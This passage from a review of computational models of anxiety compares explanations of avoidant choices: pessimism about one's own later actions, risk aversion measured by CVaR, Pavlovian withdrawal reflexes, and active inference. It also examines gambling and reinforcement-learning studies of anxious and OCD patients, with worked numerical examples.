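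A preference inference program that assumes good planning would wrongly infer that someone who stays home for fear of being hit by a car dislikes going out. It could not explain the behaviour by a dread of being hit, because however bad that would be, a good planner could go out without stepping in front of a car.

But this kind of pessimism is sometimes justified. Someone who does panic and run into the road has good reason to expect to do so. In the model, the belief is false because the simulated person always chooses the action with the highest Q_w when the time comes.

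Zorowitz and colleagues also simulated an open field with a reward of 10 on one square and a harm of −10 on another. At w = 1, every square except the harmful one has a positive value. At w = 0.5, an area of negative value surrounds the harm, and the simulated person walks around that area. At w = 0, the area is larger and the detour is longer.

The fear also spreads gradually. In the example of the walk, the first round of learning lowers only the value of the kerb, the second also lowers the value of the pavement, and the third the value of the doorstep, so the person becomes more afraid without anything bad happening. This fills a gap in simpler theories. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* argues that avoidance can explain why a harmful belief persists but not why it grows. In one simulation by Zorowitz and colleagues,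 with w = 0.6, the fear spread until the simulated person no longer expected to reach the reward and stopped acting. They compare this to the depression that often follows anxiety. They add that recovery could also be slow, because even after therapy has corrected the belief, the person still has to relearn the value of each state.

### Balloons and predators

In the balloon task, a player pumps up a virtual balloon and earns money with each pump. If the balloon bursts before they stop and bank the money, they lose what they have earned from it. Earlier studies had found that more anxious people stop sooner. Zorowitz and colleagues simulated balloons that could take up to 20 pumps, with the risk of bursting concentrated around the 16th pump for low-risk balloons and the 8th for high-risk ones. As they lowered w from 1 to 0.6 to 0.2, the simulated players stopped earlier. These players' estimates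 of the risk of bursting are accurate, but they stop early because they expect to pump too many times if they continue.

This explanation requires players to decide before each pump whether to continue. *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* (Sui, Dayan and Lloyd, 2024) cites earlier research in which the best model of human play had people choosing the number of pumps before they started. Such players may still doubt that they will keep to that number, but they have less reason to worry about later choices.

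*Slow escape decisions are swayed by trait anxiety* (Fung, Qi and colleagues, 2019) reports a harder test of the theory. In a brain scanner, 28 people watched a virtual predator creep towards them along a runway 90 units long. They earned two cents for every second they stayed and could press a button to flee. The predator began to chase at an unpredictable distance, and anyone who had not fled by then lost the money from that trial and received a mild electric shock. All the predators moved at the same speeds, but "fast" ones attacked early, from an average of 50 units away, and "slow" ones attacked late, from an average of 25.

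People with higher trait anxiety, a general tendency to be anxious, fled earlier from slow predators. For each extra point people scored on a standard questionnaire, they fled when the predator was 0.57 units further away, or about 11 units for a 20-point difference. With fast predators, trait anxiety made no detectable difference to when people fled.

Zorowitz and colleagues cite this result in support of their model. They argue that waiting for a slow predator is sensible only for someone who trusts themselves to flee in time, whereas a fast predator leaves no later decision to worry about. The claim about fast predators is exaggerated. The predator started 79 units away and approached at 4 units a second, so the average attack came after about seven seconds for fast predators, ten for medium ones and thirteen for slow ones. Seven seconds is enough time for several decisions, so the model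 should predict a weaker effect of anxiety with fast predators rather than no effect, and an intermediate effect with medium ones. Yet Fung and colleagues found no significant effect with medium predators either, and their estimate was only an eighth of the one for slow predators. The results therefore match the predicted direction of the effect better than its predicted size. Fung also told PsyPost that the study can't separate the effect of a threat's delay from that of its distance.

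Anxious people might also flee early because they think capture is more likely. In *Threat visibility modulates the defensive brain circuit underlying fear and anxiety*, another experiment with a virtual predator, the true chance of capture was 50%, and people with higher trait anxiety gave higher estimates of it (a correlation of about 0.5). But Fung's result is some evidence against this explanation, because a general exaggeration of danger should have made anxious people flee sooner from fast predators too.

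The anxious participants also may not have been making a mistake. They earned less money overall, but they escaped from slow predators more often and so received fewer shocks from them. Fung and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shock to each person, which makes it less likely that anxious participants felt more pain. They may still have dreaded the shock more, and fleeing early is the right choice for someone who would give up a few cents to avoid it.

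### Beliefs about control

Pessimism about one's own actions is only one version of the theory. Zorowitz and colleagues point out that pessimism about how the world responds, or about its current state, could produce similar behaviour. One pedestrian may expect to step out without looking, another may expect drivers to ignore the red light, and a third may suspect that a car they can't see is already coming. All three may stay at home, but the first needs confidence in themselves, while the other two need evidence about traffic.

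Beliefs about the world's responses have a longer history in models of depression. *Psychiatry: Insights into depression through normative decision-making models* (Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, 2008) describes helplessness as a prior belief about the outcome entropy of actions, which is how unpredictable their results are. Suppose an action has prevented a shock all three times someone tried it. A person who began with no firm opinion might now put its success rate at 4/5, or 80%. A person whose prior belief was as strong as if they had already seen 20 successes and 20 failures would put it at 23/43, or about 53%, and would see little point in trying again. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, so the abnormality is in the second person's prior belief.

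Entropy is an imperfect measure of control. If every available action is certain to lead to the same shock, the outcome is predictable but the person has no control. Zorowitz and colleagues add that Huys and Dayan's later model of helplessness covered only single choices, so it didn't address how a lack of control affects decisions made long before the danger.

*Two Types of Pessimism in Anxiety* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, tries to measure distrust of oneself separately from distrust of the world. It gives each kind of pessimism its own parameter and compares the parameters with questionnaires on the corresponding attitudes. In an online sample, the two kinds separated in the expected direction. The pattern disappeared when the model also included learning from trial to trial, probably because the learning rate could explain some of the same choices. For now, whether the two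 beliefs can be distinguished therefore depends on what else the model includes.

### Worry as risk aversion

Chris Gagne and Peter Dayan attribute anxious avoidance to an abnormal attitude to risk. Their simulated people know the true probabilities but judge their prospects by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning* (2020) presents the theory that avoidance and worry are both optimal given an exaggerated aversion to risk.

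The worry comes from planning while nothing is happening. A person can't think through every possible future, so models of replay assume that people rehearse a few at a time, starting with those where more thought would improve their decisions most. Someone who cares only about the worst outcomes has most to gain from rehearsing disasters. The review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes how Gagne and Dayan combined such a replay model with CVaR to explain worry and rumination. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest instead that worriers give too much weight to pessimistic futures when they rehearse. Both theories predict that a worrier will lie awake imagining crashes. In Gagne and Dayan's theory, that person has the odds right and is planning as well as their caution allows, while in Zorowitz and colleagues' theory, their rehearsals are biased.

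When a risk has several stages, a person's choice can depend on when they apply CVaR. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, compare *precommitted* CVaR, which evaluates the whole sequence once from the start, with *nested* CVaR, which applies the same α again at every stage. One of their examples has four stages, each with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 1. The ordinary average for the whole sequence is 3.2. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes at any single stage is all losses, so someone using nested CVaR counts each stage as −1 and the sequence as −4. Someone using precommitted CVaR looks at the worst tenth of complete sequences. About half of those contain only one loss and total 2, and the average is about 0.9. The person using precommitted CVaR therefore takes part and the person using nested CVaR refuses, although they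 have the same beliefs, values and α. Gagne and Dayan suggest that encouraging people to look at the whole sequence might make them less averse to risk.

Nested CVaR can also greatly exaggerate a small recurring danger, because it inflates the probability again at every step. At α = 0.1, a 5% chance of death per step counts as 50%. If reaching a reward of 1 requires surviving three such steps, the reward is worth 0.95³, or about 0.86, under ordinary averaging, but only 0.5³, or 0.125, under nested CVaR.

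In another simulation, a person had to cross a grid past a pit of lava, and their steps sometimes went in the wrong direction. Lower values of α produced wider detours, similar to those in Zorowitz and colleagues' open field. With nested CVaR, the simulated person went straight to the far edge of the grid before crossing. With precommitted CVaR, they took more risk at first but kept further from the pit near the end, because early good luck made them more cautious.

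The two kinds of detour have different causes. Changing whether steps can go wrong by chance would separate them, because risk aversion explains avoidance only when they can. In Zorowitz and colleagues' field, every step goes exactly where the person intends. Someone who trusts themselves faces no risk there, so CVaR equals the ordinary value at every α, and they would walk right past the harmful square even if they were extremely risk-averse.

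### Reflexes that compete with calculation

Models with a Pavlovian controller leave the person's calculation of each action's value intact and add a second system that pushes them to withdraw. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, simulated a learner with both systems. The instrumental system learns the total reward and punishment that follow each action. The Pavlovian system learns only about punishment and favours withdrawal. A weight ω sets how much the Pavlovian system influences the choice. Because the Pavlovian system ignores rewards, later rewards can't offset the punishments it has learned about.

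The learner had to cross a grid with painful squares to reach a goal. Raising ω from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the pain but made the learner slower. At 0.9 it could hardly find the goal, so it took more steps and suffered more pain. The best compromise was a flexible ω, which was high while outcomes were still surprising and fell as the learner came to predict them. Mahajan and colleagues propose a high ω that never falls as a model of maladaptive anxiety. This fits the stronger reflex that *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning* found in patients. Mahajan and colleagues tested 28 healthy people, who touched or drew back from virtual jellyfish that could cause pain. The flexible model captured their choices and reaction times, which supports an adjustable reflex but doesn't show that the reflex stays strong in anxious people.

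A reflex can also create a false belief. In one simulated maze, a reward of 0.1 lay on the left and a reward of 1 lay on the right, behind a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5. As ω rose, the learner went right less often and so learned less about the value of that side. An observer who tested its knowledge afterwards would find that it underestimated the reward on the right, and might mistake this for the cause of the avoidance rather than a result.

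A Pavlovian model's predictions depend on which reflex the modeller chooses. According to Yamamori and Robinson, a future threat tends to inhibit movement, while a present one promotes active escape. In Fung's experiment people fled by pressing a button, so a reflex that inhibits movement should have made anxious people flee later from a slow predator, but they fled earlier. A withdrawal reflex would fit that finding, but the model would then need a further assumption to explain why anxiety made no difference with fast predators.

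### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference models perception as inferring the state of the world from observations, and action as inferring what would bring about the outcomes a person wants. The modeller gives each outcome a prior probability, which is high if the person wants it, and uses the logarithm of that probability as the outcome's utility, so there is no separate reward. In this sense a hungry person strongly "expects" to eat, even if they believe the cupboard is empty.

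In an active-inference model, if the prior for safety is about 150 times the prior for harm, harm is about 5 units worse than safety, because the natural logarithm of 150 is about 5. An action that the person believes has a 20% chance of causing harm then loses 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit. It would lose just as much if the gap were 50 units and the person believed the chance was 2%. These models also favour actions that reduce uncertainty, but in this part of the calculation, probability and value trade off as they do in expected utility.

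In this framework, an anxious person's abnormality can therefore lie in either kind of probability. If a paper reports that patients have "abnormal priors", readers need to check whether those priors describe what the patients expect or what they want. Similar confusion arises outside active inference. *Computation in Psychotherapy* explicitly uses "belief" to include finding a situation highly aversive even when nothing bad happens there, which is closer to a value.

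### One early stop, five causes

All these theories can explain why an anxious person stops pumping a balloon early. Suppose the first pump has a 10% chance of bursting the balloon, the second 20%, the third 60% and the fourth 100%. Each successful pump earns one point, and a burst loses everything. A player with one point can bank it or pump again. A player with accurate beliefs and no special fears values the second pump at 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, so they pump. They then bank two points because a third pump is worth only 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The table shows five other players, each with one abnormality, who all bank the first point because they value the second pump at less than 1.

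| Abnormality | Value of the second pump | Value if the game banks automatically after it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about oneself: w = 0.4 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Belief about the balloon: every risk of bursting seems three times as high | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Value: a burst costs an extra 4 units | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risk attitude: CVaR at α = 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reflex: a push of 0.7 against pumping | 0.9 | 0.9 |

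A simulation of any one of these players would reproduce the symptom. This would show that the abnormality is enough to cause early stopping, but a particular patient may stop for a different reason. Reproducing the symptom would be some evidence for a model if rival models couldn't do the same, but here they all can. Modellers have studied each of these causes. For example, Sui and colleagues simulate the balloon task with CVaR, and *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* attributes avoidance in a different task to greater sensitivity to punishment than to reward, which is a difference in value.

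The same ambiguity affects real data. In the sleeping-predator task, people collected tokens that they would lose if a predator woke up. Potential losses slowed people down, and the effect varied with their trait anxiety. *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations*, which reports the experiment, suggests that anxious people start with different assumptions about how likely the threat is. Zorowitz and colleagues reproduce the slowing with pessimism about later choices. Both explanations involve beliefs, but the belief a therapist would try to correct depends on which explanation they accept.

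A model fitted to people's choices can still attribute them to the wrong cause if it leaves out the true one. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), Gagne and Dayan reanalysed data from a widely used task in which people make two choices in a row, and found that many participants were highly risk-averse. Models without risk aversion had still fitted these participants' choices, but with parameters that made them look like slow learners who tended to repeat their choices.

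More informative experiments change the task to affect only one of the explanations. In the balloon example, the experimenter could tell players that the game will bank their points automatically after the next pump. The player who distrusts themselves would then pump, because they would no longer have to fear making a mistake later, while the other four would still stop.

Zorowitz and colleagues propose a similar test for another symptom. People often reject a path that begins with a large loss, such as 70 points, even when a larger gain follows. An older explanation is that they stop thinking about the path once they see the loss. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest instead that people consider the later gain but expect to miss it by choosing badly. The test is to improve the outcomes that follow the loss, which should lead pessimistic people to choose the path more often but have no effect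 on people who stop thinking at the loss.

They also predict that anxious people will value choice less than others do. Most people prefer an option that lets them choose again later, even if the choice brings no advantage, but a further choice is worth less to someone who expects to get it wrong. An exaggerated belief about danger gives people no reason to value choice less if they trust themselves to choose well.

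## Gambling tasks with known odds

If a computer offers someone an even chance of winning £10 and they believe the stated odds, a cautious choice should reflect what they value. Several research groups have offered anxious people such gambles, and most analyse the choices with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of decisions under risk.

Prospect theory separates risk aversion from loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Someone who prefers a sure £4 to an even chance of £10 or nothing is risk-averse. Loss aversion can't explain that choice, because neither option involves a loss. Someone who turns down an even chance of winning £10 or losing £8 could be averse to risk, to losses or to both.

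### More risk aversion, equal loss aversion

Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety*, used both kinds of gamble to measure risk aversion and loss aversion separately. They compared 23 healthy people with 25 people who had generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent and excessive worry. None of the anxious participants was taking psychiatric medication, but 13 were also in a major depressive episode.

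Each person made 296 choices. In 196 mixed trials, they could either decline and get nothing or accept an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. In 100 gain-only trials, they chose between a small sure gain and an even chance of a larger gain or nothing. The researchers used a practice round to find the point at which each person wavered, then centred the amounts on it so that many choices would be close. Each gamble came in the middle of a memory test about the positions of two faces or light bulbs. Whether the faces looked happy or fearful made no difference to risk or loss aversion.

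The researchers then fitted these equations to each person's choices, where "loss" is the size of the loss:

u(gamble) = 0.5 × gain^ρ − 0.5 × λ × loss^ρ

u(sure) = sure^ρ

If ρ is 1, twice the money has twice the utility. If ρ is below 1, each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, so the person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. The parameter λ measures loss aversion, and a λ of 2 means that losses count twice as much as equal gains. The person is more likely to accept a gamble when its advantage in utility is larger, and another parameter measures how consistently their choices follow that advantage.

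The average ρ, which measures risk aversion, was 0.56 in the anxious group and 0.88 in the controls. After a transformation to even out the spread of the estimates, the groups were 0.72 standard deviations apart, a fairly large difference. The average λ, which measures loss aversion, was 2.01 in the anxious group and 2.07 in the controls, only 0.04 standard deviations apart. A Bayesian analysis gave modest evidence that the groups differed in risk aversion (the data were 3.3 times as likely if they did than if they did not) and modest evidence that they did not differ in loss aversion (about 3.4 times as likely if they did not than if they did). At the average values of ρ, an anxious person would give up an even chance of £10 for a sure £2.93, while a control would want £4.53.

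### What a coin toss leaves open

The anxious participants did not necessarily have unusual values, even though everyone knew the odds. The equations fix the chance of winning at 0.5, so if a person treats an even chance as something worse, the model can only account for this through ρ and λ. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that anxious people may overestimate the chance of the bad outcome, whether that outcome is a loss, a smaller gain or nothing. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what such a distortion would look like in their task.

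In a gain-only trial, a person who takes the odds at face value is indifferent when sure^ρ = 0.5 × prize^ρ, so the ratio of the sure amount to the prize is 0.5^(1/ρ). A person whose utility is proportional to the amount of money, but who gives the win a weight of w instead of 0.5, is indifferent when that ratio equals w. If ρ is 0.8, the first person's ratio is 0.42, so a second person with a w of 0.42 would switch from the sure amount to the gamble at the same point. Varying the size of the prize doesn't distinguish them, because neither ratio depends on it. The two people might differ in how erratic their choices become as the amounts grow, but using that difference to tell them apart requires trusting the model's assumptions about random error.

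Mixed trials don't distinguish the two people either. The person with accurate odds accepts when the gain is more than λ^(1/ρ) times the loss, which is 2.38 times when ρ is 0.8 and λ is 2. A person who weights the win by w and the loss by 1 − w accepts when the gain is more than λ(1 − w)/w times the loss. If w is 0.42 and their λ is about 1.7, their threshold is also 2.38 times the loss.

Under prospect theory, a person may also underweight every even chance, whether of winning or losing. The two weights then cancel in a mixed gamble, so the required ratio is λ. The table applies all three descriptions to the groups' average parameters, so its figures are rough.

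| How the person treats money and odds | Anxious group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money matters less and less; odds at face value | ρ = 0.56, λ = 2.01 | ρ = 0.88, λ = 2.07 |
| Money counts in proportion; the win has weight w and the loss 1 − w | w = 0.29, λ = 1.43 | w = 0.45, λ = 1.90 |
| Money counts in proportion; any even chance has weight w | w = 0.29, λ = 3.46 | w = 0.45, λ = 2.29 |

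Within each column, the three descriptions predict the same points of indifference but imply different levels of loss aversion. Loss aversion is equal across the groups if everyone takes the stated odds at face value, lower in the anxious group if anxious participants are pessimistic about winning, and higher in that group if they underweight every even chance. The finding of equal loss aversion, like the finding of greater risk aversion, therefore depends on the assumption that participants take the odds at face value.

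Pessimism about winning does not neatly explain the results on its own. If the anxious group had shared the controls' λ of 1.90, a w of 0.29 would have made them demand gains 4.6 times the loss, but their parameters imply a ratio of only about 3.5. Also, w need not represent a belief. A person who judges gambles by conditional value at risk with an α of 0.86 acts as if a 50% chance of winning were 42%, but would correctly report it as 50%.

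### Varying the odds

The explanations are easier to tell apart when the chance of winning varies. A person with a ρ of 0.8 who takes the odds at face value is cautious about any chance of a gain. They would accept about £2.40 instead of a 5% chance of £100, and about £93.80 instead of a 95% chance. Many people instead overweight small chances and underweight large ones. A common formula for this is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ). At a γ of 0.39, an even chance counts as 42%, as before, but a 5% chance counts as 22% and a 95% chance as 73%. Someone with this weighting who values money in proportion to its amount would value the 5% chance at £22 and the 95% chance at £73.

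Real choices do reverse in this way. In *Feedback Influences Discriminability and Attractiveness Components of Probability Weighting*, 70% of choices were risk-seeking when people had a small chance of a gain, but only 10% were when the chance was large. For losses, 24% of choices were risk-seeking when the chance was small and 75% when it was large. The diminishing value of money can't produce this reversal by itself.

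Varying the odds would not distinguish the person with accurate odds from someone whose weights happened to be p^(1/ρ) if each gamble had only one prize, because the two would match at every probability. Adding a second prize would distinguish them. For an even chance of £100 or £50, the person with a ρ of 0.8 would accept £74, while the person who gives the better prize a weight of 0.42 would accept £71.

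George, Sheynin and colleagues (2019), in *Diminished Value Discrimination in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, used two-outcome gambles with five probabilities ranging from 5% to 95%. The 126 trials included gains only, losses only and mixtures, so they could estimate the value of money, loss aversion and probability weighting together. The 15 patients with generalised anxiety disorder and the 14 with social anxiety disorder did not differ reliably from 20 controls on any of these measures. The study is the most direct test of whether anxious patients distort stated odds, but groups this small would often miss a difference as large as the one Charpentier and colleagues reported.

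Results were similar in healthy volunteers. Hagiwara, Mochizuki and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear Probability Weighting in Depression and Anxiety*, gave 68 young adults 120 choices between hypothetical gambles with varied odds. Anxiety predicted neither the value people placed on extra money nor how they weighted the odds. People with more symptoms of depression had weights closer to the true probabilities. Each gamble had a single prize, so separating value from weighting relied partly on the assumed shapes of the value and weighting curves.

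### Conflicting results

Ferrari, Alexander and Seriès (2025), in *Risk and Loss Aversion and Attitude to COVID and Vaccines*, repeated Charpentier's task online with 148 trials and the same equations. Of their 115 participants, 54 scored high on a questionnaire about symptoms of generalised anxiety. Average λ was higher in the more anxious group than in the less anxious one (2.54 versus 2.13), while average ρ did not differ reliably (0.95 versus 0.92), which is the reverse of the earlier result.

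The evidence for greater loss aversion in anxious people is weak. The data were only about twice as likely if the groups differed as if they did not. The link appeared with one anxiety questionnaire but not with another, although scores on the two correlated at 0.83. It also fell just short of significance in the best-fitting version of the model, which treated all participants as one population. Still, Ferrari and colleagues cite an earlier study that also found more loss aversion but no more risk aversion in anxious people. That study used only mixed gambles.

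The 2017 and 2025 experiments used the same equations, so the ambiguity between values and weights can't explain why they disagree. If anxiety made people generally pessimistic about odds, the anxious online participants should have been more cautious in gain-only trials, but they weren't. The results may differ because everyone in Charpentier's anxious group had a diagnosis, while Ferrari's participants came from the general population. The payment schemes may also have mattered. Charpentier's participants received the average of ten randomly chosen trials, whereas Ferrari's saw the result of every gamble and earned a bonus of up to £1 in proportion to their final total. Good and bad luck largely cancel out over 148 gambles, so a person who cares about the total has reason to accept bets they would refuse one at a time. This could have hidden a difference in risk aversion, and average ρ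 was much closer to 1 online.

Making people anxious on the spot does not seem to change their gambling. Charpentier, Hindocha and colleagues (2016), in *Anxiety promotes memory for mood-congruent faces but does not alter loss aversion*, had 55 healthy people choose among mixed gambles, sometimes under threat of unpredictable electric shocks. The threat raised average anxiety from 2.7 to 5.8 on a ten-point scale. Under threat, people decided faster but accepted about as many gambles as they did without it, and a model in which threat had no effect on loss aversion did about nine times better than one in which it did. Trait anxiety made no difference either.

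Loss aversion might seem more likely in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), because people with OCD have distressing fears of bad events and repeat actions to prevent them. Sip, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018), in *Increased Loss Aversion in Unmedicated Patients with Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, offered people 256 coin tosses with gains and losses of $5 to $20. Average loss aversion (λ) was 1.57 in 14 unmedicated patients, compared with 1.16 in 29 medicated patients and 1.13 in 34 controls. The difference appeared at both study sites, but λ was unrelated to trait anxiety.

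Sip and colleagues also looked at tosses with equal gains and losses. The diminishing value of money should not change how often people refuse these tosses as the stakes grow, because it shrinks gains and losses alike. Loss aversion should make refusals more common, as they were among the unmedicated patients, but so should pessimism about the odds. To someone who gives winning a 42% chance, a $5 toss is worth −$0.80 and a $20 toss −$3.20. A person with no loss aversion who put the chance of winning at 39% would have the patients' λ of 1.57.

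Studies of OCD that varied the odds have produced contradictory results on risk aversion. George and colleagues found that extra money added less value for their 10 patients with OCD than for controls, which implies more caution about gains, and they found no difference in probability weighting. Aranovich, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2017), in *A Model-based Analysis of Decision Making Under Risk*, tested 29 people with OCD, 29 with hoarding disorder and 28 controls on gambles for $25, $350 or $1,000. On a scale where $25 is worth 0 and $1,000 is worth 1, someone who values money in proportion to its amount would put $350 at 0.33. The controls averaged 0.70 and the patients 0.54, so the patients were less risk-averse. Both papers describe patients as less sensitive to outcomes, even though their results have opposite implications for caution.

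Aranovich and colleagues found that people with OCD weighted probabilities differently from controls. At each group's average weighting, a 5% chance of a prize counts as about 8% for controls and 3% for people with OCD, while a 90% chance counts as 86% and 93%. They mention that such weights can be interpreted as optimism or pessimism, which is more a matter of outlook than of preference. On this interpretation, the patients were pessimistic about unlikely wins but optimistic about likely ones, so they did not generally expect the worst.

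The largest sample comes from *Delay Discounting and Risk Tolerance in Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, in which Lempert, Huber and colleagues (2024) compared 268 unmedicated adults with OCD and 256 controls in five countries. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Exploring Decision Making in People with Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, the participants made 60 hypothetical choices between a sure gain and a gamble, and the groups did not differ, even when the patients also had anxiety. This result deserves more weight than those of the smaller studies, but the task included only gains, so it can't settle the question of loss aversion.

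An average can hide subgroups, however. In *Doubt in the Insula*, patients with OCD were no more risk-averse than controls overall, but all seven risk-averse patients mainly had symptoms of doubt and checking. The researchers looked for this pattern only after finding no group difference, so the finding needs to be replicated. In *Trait-related decision making impairment in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2015) found that patients did as well as controls in a dice game with known odds but worse in a card game where they had to learn which decks were good. That fits a problem with forming beliefs better than a problem with values.

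### From money to feared harms

Telling someone the odds of a coin toss can correct a false belief about the coin, but it doesn't change a belief that planes often crash. Ordinary choices in a gambling task are therefore no evidence that a person's fears are well calibrated. Unusual choices are also hard to interpret, because the feared events in phobias are mostly rare, and how a person weights an even chance may be weak evidence of how they weight a chance of one in a thousand.

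The outcomes in gambling tasks also differ from those that anxious people fear. Losing a few pounds in a bet is unpleasant, but it doesn't resemble a crash or six hours of terror. Aranovich and colleagues point out that their patients might be bold with money and still unusually cautious about physical safety. Researchers disagree about how consistent a person's attitude to risk is across different areas of life. According to Aranovich and colleagues, economists tend to find more consistency than psychologists do.

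Ferrari and colleagues also asked participants about caution during the COVID-19 pandemic, including vaccination, masks and following official guidance. Neither risk aversion nor loss aversion in the gambling task predicted the answers, but people who felt more anxious at the time of the study reported slightly more caution. The payment scheme may have made the gambling measures less informative. Risk aversion could also lead someone either to accept a vaccine or to refuse it, depending on whether they fear the disease or the side effects more.

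In a gambling task, distress that people expect to feel can also look like loss aversion. *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* (2026) models people who dread a possible loss while they wait for the result. Greater dread makes a mixed gamble less attractive, just as a higher λ does. Changing the length of the wait could help separate the two, because people have no time to dread a result they learn immediately.

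A more relevant test would state the odds of the feared event itself, not just ask people to bet money on it. An experimenter could tell someone who is afraid of spiders that one box in twenty contains a spider, let them watch the boxes being filled, and offer them money to open one at random. The experimenter could then vary the number of spiders and the payment separately to measure how refusals depend on the risk.

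## Learning tasks with unknown danger

Few real dangers come with stated odds. People learn how risky a dog or a road is partly from experience, and researchers imitate this with tasks in which participants learn by trial and error which choices bring a shock, a loss or a scream. The researchers know the true chances and record every choice and outcome. They then fit a learning model to estimate what each person came to expect and how much the outcomes mattered to them. If the model is right, these estimates separate the person's beliefs from their values.

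### From choices to parameters

Most of these models revise an estimate after each outcome by a fraction of the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and η is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Someone who puts the chance of a scream at 20% and then hears one raises their estimate to 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44, or 44%, if η is 0.3, but only to 28% if η is 0.1.

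The estimates then determine how attractive each option is:

attractiveness = β_r × chance of reward − β_p × chance of punishment

The sensitivities β_r and β_p are the weights the person gives to coins and screams, and the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(attractiveness). Suppose β_r is 4 and β_p is 3. A risky option with a 70% chance of a coin and a 20% chance of a scream has an attractiveness of 2.8 − 0.6 = 2.2. A safe option with a 35% chance of a coin has an attractiveness of 1.4, so the person takes the risk about 69% of the time. If hearing a scream raises their estimate of the chance of another from 20% to 44% and nothing else changes, the risky option's attractiveness falls to 1.48 and they choose it about 52% of the time.

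Someone who still puts the chance of a scream at 20%, but whose β_p is 6.6, would also take the risk 52% of the time. Telling these two people apart takes a long series of choices. After two quiet trials, the fast learner's estimate falls back to about 22% and they become bold again, while the person who hates the scream stays reluctant. To fit the model, a computer searches for the values of η and β that make a person's whole series of choices most probable.

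| Parameter | What it measures | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far one outcome shifts an estimate | How beliefs form |
| Reward or punishment sensitivity | How strongly an expected outcome affects choice | Value, if the estimates match the person's beliefs |
| Choice noise | How often choices depart from the more attractive option | Neither |
| Pavlovian bias | How strongly an expected punishment inhibits action | Neither |

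The condition in the second row matters because the estimates come from the update rule, not the participant. Suppose someone learns at a normal speed but always thinks a scream is twice as likely as the rule implies. The model has no parameter for this, so it can match their choices only by doubling β_p, which makes the false belief look like a strong dislike of screams.

### Weighing coins against screams

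The best evidence for a difference in value comes from *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*. On each of 200 trials, participants chose between two pictures. One paid a coin more often but sometimes also produced a scream mixed with a high-pitched tone. The other paid less often and never produced the sound. The chances drifted during the task, so participants had to keep learning. The analysis included 369 people in a first sample and 629 in a preregistered replication.

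Afterwards, participants rated how anxious they had felt during the task. In both samples, the more anxious people chose the risky picture less often and earned fewer coins as a result. The fitted models suggested that more anxious people gave the sound more weight relative to the coin and were slower to revise their estimates of how likely the sound was. In both samples, only the difference in weight explained a significant part of the link between anxiety and avoidance.

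How anxious people felt during the task was only weakly correlated with the relative weight of the two outcomes. The correlation was about 0.15 in size, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation between people. Symptoms of generalised anxiety predicted how anxious people felt during the task, but not their choices or any of the model's parameters.

Participants also set their own volume, so some may have heard a worse sound than others. When the researchers accounted for how unpleasant each person had found the sound, anxious people still avoided the risky picture more, but the difference in weight no longer explained why. This result is hard to interpret because an unpleasantness rating may reflect the volume, but it may also reflect how much the person dislikes such sounds, which is the value the researchers were trying to measure. After the task, the researchers asked about anxiety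 and unpleasantness but not about how likely people had thought the sound was, so some of the extra weight could come from an exaggerated belief.

### Reflexes under threat

If people simply hate losing points, they should learn whatever response prevents a loss. A Pavlovian reflex to hold back helps only when the right response is to do nothing. *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning* used this difference to compare 58 healthy people with 43 people who had mood or anxiety disorders. Participants had to learn how to respond to four kinds of cue: press a button to win points, press to avoid losing them, hold back to win, or hold back to avoid losing. In some blocks they were at risk of an electric shock, whatever they did. The aim was to make them anxious about being shocked, so they received only four shocks in 480 trials.

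The patients' stronger reflex under threat was fairly clear (p = 0.006), but other parts of the analysis weaken this result. The best-fitting version of the model treated patients and healthy people as a single population, and the strength of the reflex was not reliably related to self-reported anxiety. The patient group was also mixed, as most had both generalised anxiety disorder and major depression, while six had depression alone.

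Binti Affandi, Pike and Robinson (2021), in *Threat of shock promotes passive avoidance, but not active avoidance*, tested 59 healthy people on a similar task. Under threat of shock, participants responded correctly on 40% of trials when they had to press to avoid a loss, compared with 49% when they had to press to win. The difference was not significant in safe blocks. Threat did not change the Pavlovian parameter in the fitted model, even though the pattern looks like a reflex to hold back. Threat may strengthen the reflex only in patients, since it did not reliably do so in the healthy group of the earlier experiment either. Or it may inhibit action in a way the parameter does not capture.

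### When the danger changes

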